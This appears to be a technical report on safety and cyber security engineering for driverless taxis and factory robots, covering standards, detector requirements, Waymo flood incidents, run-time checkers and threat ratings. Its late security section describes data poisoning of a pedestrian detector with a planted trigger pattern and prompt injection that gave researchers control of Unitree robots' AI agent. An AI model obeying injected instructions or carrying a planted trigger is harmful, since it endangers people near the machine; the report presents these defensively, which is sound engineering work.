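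| 3. Unknown, hazardous | A combination of events that nobody has imagined | Searches for it in traffic, simulation and accident records |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | An odd scene that the taxi would handle well | Nothing until the search turns it up |

Searching moves scenarios from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous). Redesigning the system or restricting its use moves them from area 2 to area 1 (known and not hazardous). The developer has to show that the scenarios remaining in areas 2 and 3 pose no unreasonable risk. For area 3 this seems impossible, because undiscovered scenarios can't be counted.

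I. J. Good published a partial answer in 1953 and credited it largely to Alan Turing. The method uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how often new ones will appear. Suppose test cars drive a million hours and their developers log 20 different triggering conditions, five of which occurred only once. New conditions should then keep appearing at about five per million hours, or 5 × 10^-6 per hour. If one in 100 of these caused serious harm, the unknown conditions would contribute 5 × 10^-8 per hour, more than half of the 9 × 10^-8 in the taxi's budget for everything except hardware. The estimate works only if the developers recognise each new condition when they see it and the test cars drive where the taxis will.

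ISO 21448 requires developers to find and reduce weaknesses but gives little detail on how a learned component comes to have them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds some of that detail. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among countries than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence and covers a component from its safety requirements through data, training and testing to monitoring in service. It calls for engineers to specify the data and check it for defects, much as they would a physical part, and to give a reasoned argument that the finished component is safe enough.

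ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to choose and defend the permitted error rates. Conventional standards go further and prescribe development methods for each level of risk. Adler and Klaes explain why it is hard to prescribe such methods for machine learning. At the highest safety integrity level (SIL) used in general industry, a function may fail in only one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 uses. In 2022, they wrote that learned classifiers typically gave a wrong answer in one in ten to one in 1,000 cases, even after developers had applied the usual precautions. Classifiers have improved since then, but the gap was so wide that developers could not assume any list of good practices would close it.

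### From a hazard to a requirement for the detector

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that starts with the vehicle's operating limits and the dangerous scenarios within them, then sets requirements for the whole vehicle, and then for its learned components. It also distinguishes mistakes in the vehicle's picture of its surroundings from bad decisions that it would make even with a perfect picture.

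One hazard for the illustrative taxi is hitting a person who steps into its lane. The taxi travels at up to 50 km/h on city streets. At that speed, it needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², and a half-second delay between detection and full braking adds another 7. If the person steps out 30 metres ahead, the taxi has about 7 metres to spare. Its detector processes ten images a second, and the taxi covers 1.4 metres between images, so five missed images use up the margin. The requirement should therefore allow no more than four. Avoiding a person who steps out less than 23 metres ahead requires a different remedy, such as a lower speed past parked cars.

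How often may the detector break this rule? Suppose the developer allocates 10^-8 serious events per hour to this hazard and a taxi meets such a pedestrian once every 100 hours. If every failure causes serious harm, the permitted rate is

10^-8 per hour / 10^-2 encounters per hour = 10^-6 per encounter.

The requirement might then read as follows:

- *Objects:* every person at least 80 centimetres tall and at least half visible, in the taxi's lane or moving towards it.
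- *Distance:* up to 30 metres ahead.
- *Conditions:* day and night, in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour.
- *Permitted misses:* no more than four images in succession.
- *Permitted failures:* one encounter in a million.

An engineer can test this requirement, unlike "the taxi shall detect pedestrians reliably", but it still has gaps. The height limit covers toddlers and wheelchair users but excludes somebody who has fallen over. Uber's software might also have passed, because it kept detecting the woman and lost only the record of her movement. The developer therefore also needs a requirement for tracking people from one image to the next.

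Shahbeigi and Hawkins report a more basic problem, which is that the concept of a pedestrian is hard to specify completely. They recommend specifying part of it instead. For example, an engineer can describe how the joints of a human body move in relation to one another without defining everything that counts as a person. They expect run-time monitoring to cover some of what the description leaves out.

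The requirement also determines which data the developer has to collect. If the developer distinguishes five kinds of light, four of weather, six of person and three degrees of visibility, there are 360 combinations. To be 95% confident that the detector fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters for one combination, the developer needs about 3,000 such encounters without a failure, because a detector that failed at exactly that rate would have no failures in 3,000 encounters only about 5% of the time. Testing all 360 combinations this way takes more than a million encounters. Some combinations, such as a wheelchair user at night in heavy rain, hardly ever occur on the road, so the developer has to stage or simulate them.

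People also have to label the images, and they do not do it consistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which participants sorted the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are less ambiguous than web pages, but labellers still need a written rule for cases such as a person reflected in a shop window or sitting on a motionless scooter.

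### Why a good average can hide a dangerous detector

Developers often report the share of pedestrians that a detector finds across all test images. This overall rate gives a miss at 100 metres, where the taxi still has plenty of time, the same weight as a miss at 25 metres. It also hides failures on small groups. If wheelchair users make up 0.2% of the people in the images and the detector misses half of them, the rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

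The average also doesn't show whether misses come singly or in runs, and the taxi's requirement depends on this. Misses tend to persist from one image to the next, as false alarms do, because the coat, the light and the background hardly change in a tenth of a second. A detector that misses 5% of images is therefore likely to miss five in a row more often than it would if the misses were independent. With independent misses, the chance would be 0.05^5, or 3.1 × 10^-7, which is well within the limit.

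| Assumption about misses | Images missed | Failures per encounter | Compared with 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 3 × 10^-7 | 3 times lower |
| After a miss, the detector misses the next image 80% of the time | 5% | 2 × 10^-2 | 20,000 times too high |
| Independent, but the detector never sees one pedestrian in 1,000 | 5.1% | 10^-3 | 1,000 times too high |

The three detectors have almost the same average accuracy. To tell them apart, the developer has to test them on continuous sequences and count failed encounters instead of failed images.

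After testing, the team examines every failed encounter for a common trigger, such as low sun. The team can then add scenes with that trigger to the training data, but retraining changes the whole detector and may weaken it elsewhere, so the team has to repeat the old tests as well.

Alternatively, the taxi can drive more slowly when the sun is low. At 30 km/h it needs only 10 metres to stop, so the detector has to miss the pedestrian in 24 consecutive images to fail, rather than five. For the detector in the second row of the table, this cuts failures from one in 50 encounters to about one in 3,000, which is still hundreds of times more than the target allows. The improvement also depends on the view changing as the taxi gets closer, because extra images don't help if the detector can't recognise the pedestrian from any distance.

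### Slowing down for a flood without stopping

A vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond dangerously, as Waymo's recall of 3,791 driving systems in May 2026 illustrates. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), one of the company's cars came to a flooded stretch of road on 20 April, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The filing gives 40 miles per hour as the road's speed limit, though some press reports gave it as the car's speed. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported from San Antonio that the water swept the car into a creek.

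In McDermid and colleagues' terms, the car's perception of its surroundings was good enough but its decision was wrong, so a better water detector alone would not have kept it out of the creek. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a later Waymo recall over motorway construction zones, lists both wrong priorities and failed recognition as possible causes.

Slowing down is a sensible first response. Most water on roads is shallow, cameras show its surface but not its depth, and a taxi that stopped for every puddle would be useless in the rain. If the car still can't judge the depth after slowing, the safe default is to stop. At 40 miles per hour, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², stopping takes about 49 metres. At 20 miles per hour it takes about 15. Slowing early therefore gives the car more time to examine the water, but this only helps if the car stops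 when the depth is still unclear.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, while it continued to work on a permanent remedy. In ISO 21448 terms, the company had found a hazardous scenario and tried to move it outside the operating limits. These restrictions are quick to apply because they need no new driving behaviour, but they work only if somebody knows about the water before a car gets there.

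On 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own operational triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A journalist at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) was riding in another Waymo car that got stuck three times in the same storm. She said that it entered one flooded road at normal speed and later, under a bridge, took the right-hand lane although other cars were getting through the shallower water on the left.

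Her account covers one trip, and nobody has published the car's data. But she described the car entering water at normal speed, whereas in the defect behind the recall, the car detected the water and slowed. This suggests that the car sometimes failed to recognise the flood at all. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which a weather forecast would not predict, but Waymo did not answer.

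The suspension that followed also covered Texas, where storms were only forecast, according to Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September, after software updates that included the ability to detect floodwater, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that by October, Waymo said it had fixed the issues.

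Heavy rain then flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November, and Waymo suspended its service there at about 11 a.m. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars standing in flooded streets while other traffic drove around them, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one car sat disabled in the water. The reports do not establish whether the other cars had stopped deliberately. If they had, the new behaviour was safer for the passengers than driving on, but it blocked junctions while emergency vehicles also had to get through the city. A complete flood requirement has to specify where the car should stop as well as when.

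### A simple checker for a complex planner

Since testing will not find every weakness, engineers can add a run-time monitor that catches dangerous actions as they arise. The planner, which may be very complex, proposes a path for the next few seconds. A much simpler checker tests the path against a few rules, such as keeping enough distance from every other vehicle. The taxi follows the path if it passes and otherwise carries out a prepared fallback, usually braking in its lane or pulling over. The cycle repeats several times a second.

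Checking a path is much easier than finding a good one. A checker may need only a few thousand lines of conventional code, which engineers can examine completely, while nobody can examine a large neural network that way. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a checker a guard, and argue that guards can make the whole system trustworthy even if engineers assume very little about the learned part.

The checker replaces the human supervisor, and the same multiplication applies. If the planner proposes something dangerous 10^-4 times per hour and the checker catches 99.9% of these proposals, 10^-7 per hour get through. Unlike a human supervisor, the checker never tires or loses practice, but it lacks a driver's common sense. A checker that only measures distances to other vehicles would have let Waymo's car drive into the flood.

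The best-known set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Besides following distance, it covers sideways distance, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, which is less than a promise that nobody will ever hit it. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

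d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum, B, while the rear car goes on accelerating at a until the response time is over and only then brakes, at no less than b. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance that the front car needs to stop.

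Let both cars travel at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with an acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². For a response time of 0.5 seconds,

d = 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 − 39.1 ≈ 62 metres.

For a response time of 1.5 seconds, closer to that of a person, the distance is 111 metres.

| Response time | Own braking | Lead braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62 m |
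| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 111 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 18 m |

The proof behind RSS holds for whatever values the developer enters, so the developer makes most of the safety judgement when choosing them. At 90 km/h, 62 metres is a gap of 2.5 seconds, which is longer than many drivers leave on a busy motorway. Other cars will keep moving into it, and each time the taxi has to brake to restore the distance. A developer who finds this impractical can assume the taxi can brake at 6 m/s² and nearly halve the gap, but the guarantee then fails whenever a wet road or a worn tyre prevents the taxi from braking that hard.

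### When the checker sees what the planner sees

RSS needs measurements of the positions and speeds of other road users. If the front car is travelling at 20 m/s but the perception software reports 25, the checker accepts a gap of 62 metres when the formula requires 76 for the true speed. If the software misses a pedestrian, the checker approves the path as if the road were empty. The main objection to run-time monitors is that a checker that shares its perception with the planner protects against bad decisions but not against perception errors.

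The factory robot can often avoid the problem. A laser scanner stops it when anything enters the zone ahead, so no software has to recognise a person, and a needless stop endangers almost nobody. The taxi cannot stop for every object, such as a plastic bag, because braking hard on a motorway is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it is difficult to build a guard for self-driving cars without using learned perception.

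One proposed response is to make the checker different from the planner. If the planner relies mainly on cameras, the checker can use radar and lidar with separately developed software. The checker can also have an easier task. To decide whether the taxi must brake, it has to detect whether something solid occupies the space ahead, but it doesn't have to identify the object as a man, a trolley or street furniture. If the checker itself needs some machine learning, a simpler or different system can check it in turn, and so on until the last layer uses only conventional engineering.

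How much this helps depends on how often both systems miss the same thing. Suppose the planner's perception overlooks a dangerous obstacle 10^-4 times per hour. If the checker overlooks one in 1,000 of those obstacles, the combined rate is 10^-7 per hour. If obstacles that are hard for the cameras also tend to be hard for the checker, and it overlooks one in 20, the rate is 5 × 10^-6 per hour, or 50 times the taxi's whole budget. A developer therefore has to test the checker on the obstacles the cameras missed, because its average performance on ordinary traffic will look much better. Floodwater is difficult for both, since a check for solid objects finds nothing standing up from a flat surface. Deliberate attempts to deceive the sensors are harder still, because an attacker can look for something that fools both systems.

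### Driving with a single learned model

A requirement for the pedestrian detector makes sense only if the taxi has one. Many developers are now moving to end-to-end driving, in which one large neural network turns sensor data into a path, or even into steering and braking commands. They train much of this network on recordings of human driving.

The end-to-end approach has an advantage. When engineers divide the task, they decide which information passes from one part to the next, and the rest is lost. Uber's software lost information about the woman's movement this way. An end-to-end network may learn to use cues that nobody thought to include in a list of objects, such as other cars avoiding one lane under a flooded bridge.

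But the limit of four missed images then has no component to apply to. Developers can train the network to list the objects it detects as well, but that list may not match what determined the path. Investigators also lose the distinction between wrong perception and wrong decision. If an end-to-end car drove into a flood, they might not be able to tell whether it failed to recognise the water or recognised it and carried on. Japan raised the difficulty of finding causes, among other concerns, in the paper it submitted to the UN in October.

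Requirements already seem to lag behind the technology. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, mostly in and around the Swedish car industry. They conclude that companies often adopt new architectures, including end-to-end ones, before revising the requirements and risk analyses, which then describe a system the car no longer uses. The evidence on end-to-end driving is thin, because the chief executive they quote on the change of architecture mentions only designs that "take decisions based on situations". The interviews also cannot show whether outdated documents have led to accidents.

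Developers can still use a run-time monitor with end-to-end driving, because the monitor can check a proposed path regardless of how it was produced. Nvidia, which supplies computers and software for automated driving, announced a design of this kind in January 2026, with a conventional safety system running beside an end-to-end model. However, the monitor can no longer use the planner's list of objects and has to produce its own from the sensors. This makes the monitor more independent, as critics of shared perception wanted, but developers who adopt end-to-end driving to get rid of conventional perception software may have to keep that software for the monitor.

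## Security: attacks on machines without a human supervisor

In the earlier calculation, a taxi that stops in a motorway lane had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crash. That average applies to faults, which can occur at any moment. An attacker who can trigger the same stop may wait for fog and a lorry close behind, when the chance could be one in ten, or 1,000 times as high.

Bloomfield and colleagues found this problem in their driverless golf cart, which they studied as a taxi for private property. An attacker who altered the data reaching the speed planner could crash the cart into obstacles its lidar had detected, or apply the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

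Attackers also adapt. After engineers add a second steering channel, an attacker looks for a flaw that both channels share. The very low failure rate calculated by assuming that the channels fail independently therefore does not apply to an attack on software that runs in both.

One attack can also reach many cars. If a forged stop command reaches 100 taxis on motorways during rush hour, and each has a one in 100 chance of causing a serious crash, the attack will cause an average of one serious crash within minutes.

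### Without a driver to override

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over parts of a Jeep Cherokee through the mobile network while a Wired journalist drove it on an American highway. They switched on the wipers and then disabled the transmission, so the accelerator no longer moved the car. The journalist had agreed to the demonstration but did not know what they would do. He could still steer and got the car off the highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

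An empty driverless taxi has nobody to steer it to an exit. Its computers also control the steering at every speed, so an intruder who gained access to them could do more than the researchers did on that highway.

The EVITA method for rating security risks accounts for a driver's ability to avoid an accident. It grades controllability from C1, where an average human response avoids an accident, to C4, where nobody can avoid one. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) applies EVITA to false speed-limit messages, which could cause light or moderate injuries in several vehicles. With controllability graded C2, the easiest attack has a safety risk of R5 on a scale from R0 to R7+. A driverless car that obeyed the messages would be closer to C4 unless its own equipment corrected the error, and its risk level would rise.

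A driverless fleet also needs more outside connections than a private car. Passengers book trips, assistants answer requests for help, and the operator sends map changes and weather alerts. Each connection leads to a company server as well as a car, and Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2020 that attackers were paying more attention to manufacturers' servers.

### Rating a forged command

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the car industry's main standard for cyber security engineering. Its central method is a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers first describe the system, its connections and any assumptions, such as which messages it encrypts. They then identify what needs protection, assess the threats to it and decide what to do about each one. The following table shows these steps for a forged stop command.

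| Step | Result for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Asset | Commands from the operations centre, which nobody must be able to alter or invent |
| Damage scenario | The taxi stops in a motorway lane and a lorry hits it |
| Threat scenario | An outsider forges a stop command and the taxi obeys |
| Impact | Severe, because people could die |
| Attack paths | A forged radio message, or a stolen staff login |
| Feasibility | How easily an attacker could follow each path |
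| Risk | A value from 1 (lowest) to 5 |
| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk |

Engineers rate an attack's impact on safety, finances, operations and privacy separately, so a fleet-wide stop that injured nobody could still have a major operational impact. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) observes that rating impact takes only a general understanding of the system and its use. The feasibility of an attack depends on the details of the product.

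One way to rate an attack's feasibility is to give points for the effort it requires, so harder attacks get more points. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou et al., 2023) reproduces the standard's example values. With these values and some assumptions about the taxi, the two paths get almost equal scores.

| Factor | Forged radio message | Stolen staff login |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Under a week: 1 | Under a month: 4 |
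| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |

Feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24 and very low from 25 upwards. Both paths are therefore highly feasible. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact with high feasibility gives a risk of 5.

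The operations centre could sign each command with a secret key so that the taxi can reject forgeries, but the risk would stay at 5. If forging a signed command takes several experts more than six months and requires confidential knowledge and specialised equipment, the radio path rises to 38 points. However, a threat scenario takes the rating of its easiest path, and someone with a stolen login can have the operations centre sign the command for them.

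The operator could then require a second employee to approve each stop command, so an attacker would have to steal two logins. Unger and colleagues add the points for combined steps, which gives 22, or low feasibility. EVITA uses the rating of the hardest step, and since neither theft is difficult, the feasibility stays high. Adding the points makes sense only if the second theft takes separate work. If one email would deceive both employees, the two approvals have a common cause of failure, like two steering computers on one battery.

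| Design | Easiest path | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi obeys any stop command | Forged message | High | Severe | 5 |
| Signed commands | One stolen login | High | Severe | 5 |
| Signed commands and two approvals | Two stolen logins, separate work | Low | Severe | 3 |
| The same, but the taxi chooses where to stop | Two stolen logins, separate work | Low | Moderate | 2 |

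In the last row, the taxi treats the command as a request to find a safe stopping place. A forged command then delays passengers but should rarely injure anyone, so the impact falls from severe to moderate. This measure works even if the attacker has both logins. Even without the second approval, it would reduce the risk from 5 to 3.

### How far to trust the rating

The ratings are less exact than they look. If forging an unsigned message took two months instead of a few days, its time score would rise from 1 to 17 and its total from 10 to 26, which is very low feasibility. EVITA gives only 10 points for the same two months, so the total would be 19, which is medium feasibility, and the risk would be 4 instead of 2. Abouelnaga and Jakobs point out that the standard describes what engineers must do but doesn't define what the values mean, so two companies can follow it and rate the same attack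 differently.

The ISO scale also does not distinguish one fatal crash from fifty, because both fall in its highest class, "severe". EVITA reserves its top severity class for life-threatening injuries in several vehicles. A fleet operator who uses the four ISO classes should therefore record separately how many cars one attack could reach.

Ratings can also become outdated suddenly, because an attack that needs an expert today may need only a proficient user after somebody publishes a tool for it.

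The engineers still have to choose a treatment. They can avoid the risk by removing the remote stop command, reduce it with the measures in the table, or share it through a contract or insurance. They can also accept it if both impact and feasibility are low. Insurance is a poor treatment for the risk of injury because it pays for the damage without protecting the people in the lorry's path. The engineers then write cybersecurity goals based on the chosen treatment. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard also recommends a cybersecurity case, a documented argument that the system is secure.

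### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 demand

UN Regulation 155 (R155) is binding in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet it, though that standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. R155 has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States has not joined the agreement under which R155 was issued.

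R155 requires an authority to audit the manufacturer's cyber security management system and then examine the vehicle type itself. The management system must identify and treat risks from development through production to use on the road. Under the Italian Type Approval Authority's guidelines (2022), the manufacturer receives a certificate before the vehicle is assessed and tested. Both checks are necessary because a well-run company can still build a car with a serious flaw, and a secure car can become vulnerable if nobody maintains its security.

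R155 covers all passenger cars, including the illustrative taxi, but not the factory robot. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, it also covers light four-wheeled vehicles, but only if they have automated driving at Level 3 or above.

UN Regulation 156 (R156) covers software updates. According to Zastrow's *UN Regulation 156* (2021), the regulation aims to ensure that a vehicle's software matches the approved type and still matches it after updates. The manufacturer must therefore check whether each update affects the approval and be able to identify the software in every car.

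itemis' *UNECE R156* lists three extra conditions for over-the-air updates: the vehicle must be in a safe state during the update, a failed update must not leave it inoperable, and the user must receive information about the update. For an empty taxi, the fleet operator has to receive that information. UL's *Software Update Management System* adds that the car must be able to return to its previous state after a failed or interrupted update.

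These rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes amendments that may require manufacturers to change their update management systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group on cyber security discussed the remote operation of automated vehicles in April 2026.

### The ways in

Defenders have to consider every route of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. The main routes for vehicles and robots are the following.

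| Route | What an attacker might attempt | Typical defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Blind a camera or create a false obstacle | Comparison with sensors that work differently |
| Positioning | Imitate satellite signals to shift the car's apparent position | Comparison with wheel speeds, lane markings and the map |
| Networks | Forge messages or block them | Authenticated messages; safe driving without a connection |
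| Software updates | Install altered software | Signed updates that the car verifies |
| Remote assistance | Misuse a staff account | A second approval; few permitted commands |
| Training data | Insert misleading examples | Records of where the data came from |
| Instructions in ordinary language | Pass off text that a robot reads as an order | Limits enforced outside the language model |

A simple check on satellite positioning may not be enough to detect an attack. Suppose the taxi rejects any satellite reading that jumps by more than a metre. An attacker who knows this could shift each reading one centimetre further than the last. At ten readings a second, a taxi that relied on satellites alone would drift through the 0.9 metres to spare in its lane in nine seconds without triggering the check. Comparing the satellite position with the lane markings would reveal the drift, because the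 false signals affect only the satellite readings.

Attacks on training data, known as poisoning, happen long before the car drives. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of researchers and industrial engineers who wanted to understand how poisoning affects safety. Ordinary testing offers little reassurance, because a detector could pass 3,000 staged encounters and still fail to detect people who wear a particular pattern, if an attacker planted misleading examples with that pattern and no test includes it.

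Attackers can also use ordinary words against robots that run on large language models. Such a model processes its owner's orders and the text it reads in the same way, so it may mistake one for the other. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of AI systems that plan and act, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that injected instructions can lead a chat program to produce bad text, but can lead a system with tools to take unauthorised actions. They also note that people supervise systems with tools only intermittently.

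Their survey recommends giving the model only the permissions that a task needs, including when it controls a robot. If the factory robot had a language model, the model could choose among ten approved delivery points while a conventional controller enforced the speed limit and kept the robot in permitted aisles. A misleading label on a box might then make the robot deliver parts to the wrong bench, but could not make it drive through a closed walkway at full speed.

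### Robots that can infect one another

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree, two of them four-legged and two humanoid. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without human help.

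The published demonstration only restarted a robot. The researchers describe infection between robots and hidden programs that block new software only as possibilities, and the article reports no injuries or criminal use. Still, the disclosure shows that limited radio range does not necessarily protect a fleet. An attacker might need to reach just one machine, which would then carry the attack to the others as it moved around the site.

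Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May and published their findings after it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, the founder of a robot security company advised users to connect the robots only to isolated wireless networks and switch off Bluetooth.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cyber security institute, lists all four models as sharing the vulnerable software and rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. The general method used to rate software flaws doesn't account for where the robot is, though the same takeover is far more dangerous in a crowd than in a locked laboratory.

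Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao soon found further flaws in Unitree's robots and announced a talk on them for the December 2025 Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. In CCC's *Schedule*, they report getting in through several radio and cloud connections, and taking full control through instructions to a robot's AI agent. The injected instructions gave them control of the robot's computer, not just of what it said or where it went. Limits that exist only in software on that computer may no longer hold once an attacker controls it.

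The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a researcher disclosed two more ways to take over the research version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Unitree had corrected part of the problem in July, when its cloud service began checking whether an account belonged to a robot's owner. But no one had confirmed a software release that fixed either flaw on the robot. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* emphasises the missing ownership check, which had given any registered user access to other people's robots.

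Most of these findings concern one manufacturer's robots. Researchers choose them partly because they are affordable and easy to obtain, so the number of known flaws does not show that they are less secure than other robots. A robot may have no published flaws only because it is too expensive for independent researchers to buy.

### Limiting what an intruder can do

Authentication has to cover both the sender and the age of a command. If a driverless taxi checks only the signature, an attacker could record a genuine stop command and send it again later. Giving each command a number that the taxi accepts only once prevents this.

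Separating a vehicle's networks limits the damage an intruder can do. The passenger screen and the booking system can run on a different network from the brakes, with a gateway that passes only a few kinds of message. For example, the screen may receive the arrival time from the driving system, but it does not need to send anything to the steering. Designers should verify the separation, since Bloomfield and colleagues warn that supposedly isolated systems often turn out to be connected.

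Sensors that work in different ways can check one another. In the golf cart, the lidar could show whether something stood in front of a camera that delivered no image. The researchers also recommended testing whether the camera feed was live and whether its images were good enough. These tests help against both broken cameras and covered lenses. But agreement between two sensors is weaker evidence if an attacker can influence both, so the cross-check should include a measurement that is hard to influence from outside, such as wheel rotation.

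Remote staff only need to be able to approve a path that the taxi proposes, or ask it to pull over or return to the depot. They do not need to steer, raise the speed limit or switch off the run-time monitor, so the taxi can reject such orders whoever sends them. The monitor should check an approved path as strictly as any other, because an impostor may have approved it.

A fleet-wide command should have its own limit. If the system stops no more than 20 taxis a minute without a second approval, an intruder needs 50 minutes to stop all 1,000, and staff have time to notice. The limit also delays an operator who discovers a dangerous software error and wants to stop every car, so the second approval has to be available at night and staff have to practise it.

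Finally, the taxi must be able to reach a safe state without the network. Blocking a radio signal is much easier than forging a signed command. If taxis stop in their lanes when they lose their connection, anyone who can block the signal can stop every taxi in range. The Wuhan stoppage was reportedly caused by a lost cloud connection, and an attacker who deliberately cut the connection would have the same effect. Such an attack would lose most of its effect if the taxis could drive to the roadside using only their own equipment.

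### When one requirement undermines another

Security flaws need quick patches, but safety engineers want to test any change before it is used on the road. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe this conflict as the main difficulty in developing safety and security together. In their interviews, Saeeda and Abraham found a related backlog, with software updates outpacing recertification.

Suppose safety tests on a patch take two weeks, during which the 1,000 taxis drive 140,000 hours. There is a one in 20 chance that the patch contains a defect that causes serious harm at 10^-5 per hour. Installing it without testing then adds, on average,

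0.05 × 10^-5 × 140,000 = 0.07 serious events.

If a successful attack would cause five serious crashes, installing the patch immediately is better when the chance of such an attack in those two weeks exceeds 1.4% (0.07 / 5). Nobody knows that chance precisely, but it rises sharply once instructions for the attack are public.

The operator can also switch off the vulnerable connection for two weeks, or park the taxis if they cannot drive safely without it. Designers can make the choice easier by separating the software that handles outside messages from the software that drives. A patch to the message-handling software then needs far less testing than a patch to the driving software.

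Recovering from a failed update creates a similar conflict. Restoring the previous version keeps the car usable but brings back the flaw the update was meant to fix. An attacker might interrupt updates on purpose to keep that flaw in place. One compromise is to restore the old version but keep the vulnerable connection off until the update succeeds.

Anyone near a factory robot should be able to press its emergency stop button. A passenger who sees smoke in a driverless taxi also needs to be able to stop the car and get out, but a prankster could press the same button on a motorway. The button can therefore make the taxi pull over at the nearest safe place. It can be available to anyone inside, since a person can misuse it in only one car at a time. A remote stop needs strict authentication because someone could misuse it on many cars at once.

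Police and fire crews do not fit neatly into either group. They may need to stop or move a taxi whose operator does not answer, as San Francisco's dispatchers discovered during the blackout. A password known to every fire station would not stay secret for long. A physical control on the car that works only when the car is stationary gives crews limited power over it without exposing the fleet to remote attack.

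Redundancy can make a vehicle more reliable but less secure. A second mobile connection keeps a driverless taxi in contact when the first one fails. But if each connection has a 1% chance a year of containing a flaw that lets an intruder in, two different connections have a chance of almost 2%, because the intruder needs only one. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting the backup to requests to pull over.

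If a machine takes a majority vote of three position sensors, an attacker has to deceive at least two of them. If the chance of deceiving each sensor is 1%, and these chances are independent, the chance of deceiving at least two is about 0.03%. Most of this benefit is lost if the sensors are identical, because the chances are then not independent. Redundancy improves security when an attacker has to defeat several parts, but weakens it when defeating any one of them is enough.

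### Analysing faults and attacks together

Separate safety and security teams can easily miss these conflicts. The safety team may add a backup connection that the security team never examines, or the security team may add a login that delays an emergency stop. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that companies often keep the two teams apart. Participants in their seminar agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and R155 give no clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment, so companies have developed their own.

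Bloomfield and colleagues propose a joint assessment of safety and security in seven steps. Engineers first describe the system, decide which threats to consider, and resolve conflicts between safety and security policies. They then look for hazards in the design, identify specific attacks, rank these by the capability they require and the harm they could do, and review the remaining defences. Engineers resolve the policy conflicts before the detailed risk analysis, so they decide who may press the emergency stop, for example, before they design the button.

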